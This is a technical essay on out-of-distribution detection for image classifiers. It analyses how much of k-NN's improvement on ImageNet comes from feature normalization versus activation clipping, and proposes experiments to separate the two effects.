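Separating the effects of normalization and clipping requires results for four versions of the same detector: with neither operation, with each one alone, and with both. Sun and colleagues report three of these for the SupCon ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table shows average FPR95.

| | No clipping | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features | about 99 | no figure |
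| Normalized features | 38.47 | 26.45 |

When normalization is added first, it lowers the error by 61 points and clipping lowers it by another 12, so normalization accounts for about five times as much of the gain. The split might differ if clipping were added first, but calculating it requires the error of k-NN on clipped features without normalization, which is missing.

That result is hard to find elsewhere. Sun's dissertation also omits it. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several outlier scores combined with ReAct, but the comparison doesn't show what normalization adds to any one of them.

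### Why the missing result matters

Suppose clipping alone gave an error of 60. Normalization would then account for 61 points of the reduction if counted first (from 99.5 to 38.5), but 34 if counted second (from 60 to 26.5). Clipping would account for 40 points if counted first and 12 if counted second. The total is 73 points either way. The shares depend on the order because either operation alone would detect some of the same OOD images, and those images are counted toward whichever operation comes first.

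"First" and "second" refer here only to the accounting. They don't say whether the detector clips a feature vector before or after scaling it.

One solution is to average each operation's gain over both orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value. With the hypothetical error of 60, normalization accounts for 47 points of the gain and clipping for 26. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of the missing result.

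| Error with clipping alone (hypothetical) | Normalization, counted second | Normalization, average | Clipping, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| 60 | 33.6 | 47.3 | 25.8 |
| 38.47 | 12.0 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 32.3 | 40.8 |

The averages are equal when clipping alone reduces the error as much as normalization alone, so normalization has the larger share of the gain unless clipping alone brings the error below 38.47.

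Clipping alone might remove much of the difference in norm that Sun and colleagues blame for the failure of raw distances. A cap can't lengthen the short vectors that make raw distances misleading, but it could shorten the ID vectors. In the earlier example, an ID image has 100 units at 2 and an OOD image has 200 units at 1, a pattern that Park, Chai and colleagues' results suggest for a SupCon ResNet-50. A cap of 1 lowers the ID norm from 20 to 10 and leaves the OOD norm at 14.1, so the OOD vector is now longer. Running Sun and colleagues' detector with clipping but without normalization would show how much clipping achieves alone.

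The shares also depend on the scale. Normalization accounts for 84% of the total gain in percentage points when counted first. Its share is 72% on a logarithmic scale, because normalization divides the error by 2.6 and clipping divides it by 1.5. The shares can't be calculated for AUROC because Sun and colleagues don't report it for the unnormalized detector.

### A complete set of four results

Fang and colleagues report results for a related pair of changes to the energy score, with neither change, each alone, and both together. One change adds their kernel PCA detector, CoRP, and the other clips the features before computing the energy. The first four columns of numbers are average FPR95 on ImageNet, and the last two are the gain from each change, averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be added.

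| Network | Energy | With CoRP | With clipping | With both | CoRP, average gain | Clipping, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.41 | 32.65 | 31.43 | 17.68 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| MobileNet | 62.39 | 44.70 | 48.91 | 34.66 | 16.0 | 11.8 |

On the ResNet-50, CoRP lowered the error by 26 points on its own and by 14 when added to clipping. Clipping lowered it by 27 points on its own and by 15 when added to CoRP. Each operation's gain was almost halved when the other was already in use. The overlap was smaller on MobileNet, where CoRP lowered the error more than clipping did.

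These results show that the order of the changes can matter a lot in practice, and that the change with the larger share of the gain can differ between networks. They can't replace the missing k-NN result, because CoRP adds a new score instead of normalizing an existing one, and the clipping affects only the energy.

### Operations and causes

Even a complete table for k-NN would show only how much of the gain comes from each operation, not how much comes from changing the geometry and how much from removing extreme activations. Clipping lowers high activations and also changes lengths and angles. Normalization also lowers high activations in long vectors. For example, it turns (5, 1, 1, 1) into about (0.94, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19), although the first activation is still five times as large as the others.

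Normalization's 61-point gain depends on the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them, and would be exactly the same without spikes in individual units. If a detector applied the same random rotation to every feature vector, each spike would spread over all the units. An activation of 5 on one of 2,048 units would become 2,048 values with a typical size of 0.11. But all lengths and angles would stay the same, so the rotation wouldn't change k-NN scores, whether or not the features were normalized. Spikes may still be one reason why the original norms vary.

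Clipping depends on the choice of units, so either cause could explain its 12-point gain. The four experiments below are proposals, though some published results come from similar experiments.

### Clipping in a rotated basis

The most direct test is to rotate the features randomly, clip them, and then normalize. Rotated values can be negative, so the detector needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. For a fair comparison, the limits should also shorten vectors as much as ordinary clipping does. In the earlier calculation with exponentially distributed activations, clipping a tenth of the units reduced a typical length from 28 to 23. A similar calculation suggests the same reduction in a random basis would require clipping about a fifth of the values.

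If clipping the rotated features still gains about 12 points, the improvement comes from a general change in geometry. If the gain disappears, the improvement depends on high activations in particular units. Ruling out chance would require several random rotations.

### Clipping after normalization

When a detector clips before normalizing, a vector's final direction depends partly on its original length. Clipping after normalization removes this dependence. If the gain remains in that order, it likely comes from removing activations that are high relative to the rest of the image's vector. If the gain disappears, it probably came from the dependence on length, which would favor the geometric explanation.

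This test needs a second normalization after the clipping, because clipping unit vectors can leave them with different lengths. With a cap of 0.3, (1, 0, 0, 0) shrinks to length 0.3 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) shrinks to length 0.6. The cap should also be a percentile of the normalized activations.

### Matching the norms

Another experiment keeps the direction of every OOD vector but gives it the norm of a randomly chosen ID test vector. If the error of raw k-NN then falls from 99 to near 38, the difference in norm between ID and OOD images explains most of the failure. If it stays high, the main problem is something else, possibly variation in norm within the feature bank.

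A related test separates clipping's effect on a feature vector's direction from its effect on the vector's length. A cap of 1 turns (5, 1, 1, 1), which has length 5.3, into (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2. One version of the test combines the clipped direction with the original length, giving (2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6), and the other combines the original direction with the clipped length, giving (1.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). If raw k-NN improves mainly with the clipped directions, the result favors the removal of extreme activations as the explanation, whereas improvement mainly with the clipped lengths favors geometry.

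In the closest published experiment, Müller and Hein rescaled OOD vectors and could make the Mahalanobis detector accept all of the images or none. This shows that length alone can determine whether the detector accepts an image, but they multiplied every OOD vector by the same factor and did not test k-NN. Where OOD photographs have longer vectors than ID images, as they often do in NINCO, matching the norms would shorten the OOD vectors, which could make a raw Mahalanobis detector worse.

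Fang and colleagues' PCA results also support the geometric explanation. On MobileNet, correcting for length in the test vector alone lowered the FPR95 of the combined score by 7.3 points, most of the 11.7-point reduction from PCA on normalized features. The same correction also brought most of the gain on the ResNet-50.

### Standardizing each unit

If one unit's standard deviation is five times another's, differences in that unit typically count 25 times as much in a squared distance. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation on the training data removes this imbalance. It doesn't cap extreme values, so an activation six standard deviations above the mean remains six standard deviations above it.

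If standardizing the units before normalization gains as much as clipping does, and clipping then adds nothing, clipping probably works by making the units' weights more equal, which would support the geometric explanation. If clipping still adds about 12 points after standardization, its gain more likely comes from removing extreme activations. The standardization should not subtract the mean, because that would change the angles between vectors.

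*ReMaD* (2026) points out that Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after whitening, which removes correlations between features and gives each one a variance of 1. Standardization sets the variances to 1 but leaves the correlations. *ReMaD* also warns that whitening can magnify irrelevant features with little variance, and proposes keeping only the directions with the most variance. Standardization could magnify those features too, so a poor result from it would not be strong evidence that extreme activations matter.

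Accounting for the covariance gave a 10-point benefit in Müller and Hein's NINCO results, so reweighting can produce a gain of this size without clipping any activations.

### Does normalization do more on other networks?

*OODD* repeats the finding that ID images have larger raw distances as if it were true of k-NN in general. Results from other networks suggest that normalization's advantage is larger than usual on the SupCon ResNet-50.

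Müller and Hein's results on 44 networks allow a rough check, although they show the effect of normalization on Mahalanobis distance and of clipping on a different detector, the energy score. Normalization gained 7.6 points on average and clipping gained 2.0. On the SupCon network, the gains were 51 and 5 points. Normalization did better on 33 networks, including one on which both operations did harm. Clipping did better on the other 11, including all three EfficientNetV2 networks. On the largest of these three, clipping gained 16.8 points and normalization 6.7.

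The two operations can be compared more closely on the ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy. The table shows how much normalization lowered the FPR95 of PCA in Fang and colleagues' tests, and how much clipping lowered the FPR95 of normalized k-NN. The clipped k-NN results come from Park, Jung and Teoh, who probably used the same network.

| Test set | Gain from normalization (PCA) | Gain from clipping (k-NN) |
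|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 28.2 | 22.0 |
| SUN | 22.5 | 13.8 |
| Places | 15.5 | 9.1 |
| Textures | 37.9 | 2.6 |

Normalization gained more than clipping on every test set, but much of its lead comes from Textures. On the other three sets, normalization gained an average of 22 points and clipping gained 15, a far smaller difference than on the SupCon network. The table also counts normalization's gain before clipping's, which favors normalization if their effects overlap.

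The result for raw k-NN on this network is also missing. If it were 65, for example, normalization would add only about 11 points, slightly less than clipping, even with normalization counted first. Normalization can also hurt detection, as in Galesso and colleagues' tests on road scenes, where cosine similarity did worse than raw distance.

Some published "k-NN" results may come from raw features. Hassan and colleagues define the score as the average Euclidean distance to the k nearest training vectors and mention no normalization. Their FPR95 for a ReLU ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 30.43, close to the 30.77 that Fang and colleagues report for normalized k-NN on another ResNet-18. Either raw distances work well on that network, or Hassan and colleagues' code normalizes the features and their definition omits that step.

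A fair test would compare all four versions on a SupCon network, several cross-entropy networks and a transformer, with k and the cap chosen separately for each version. Sun and colleagues' value of k = 1,000 suits their normalized detector but may disadvantage a raw one.
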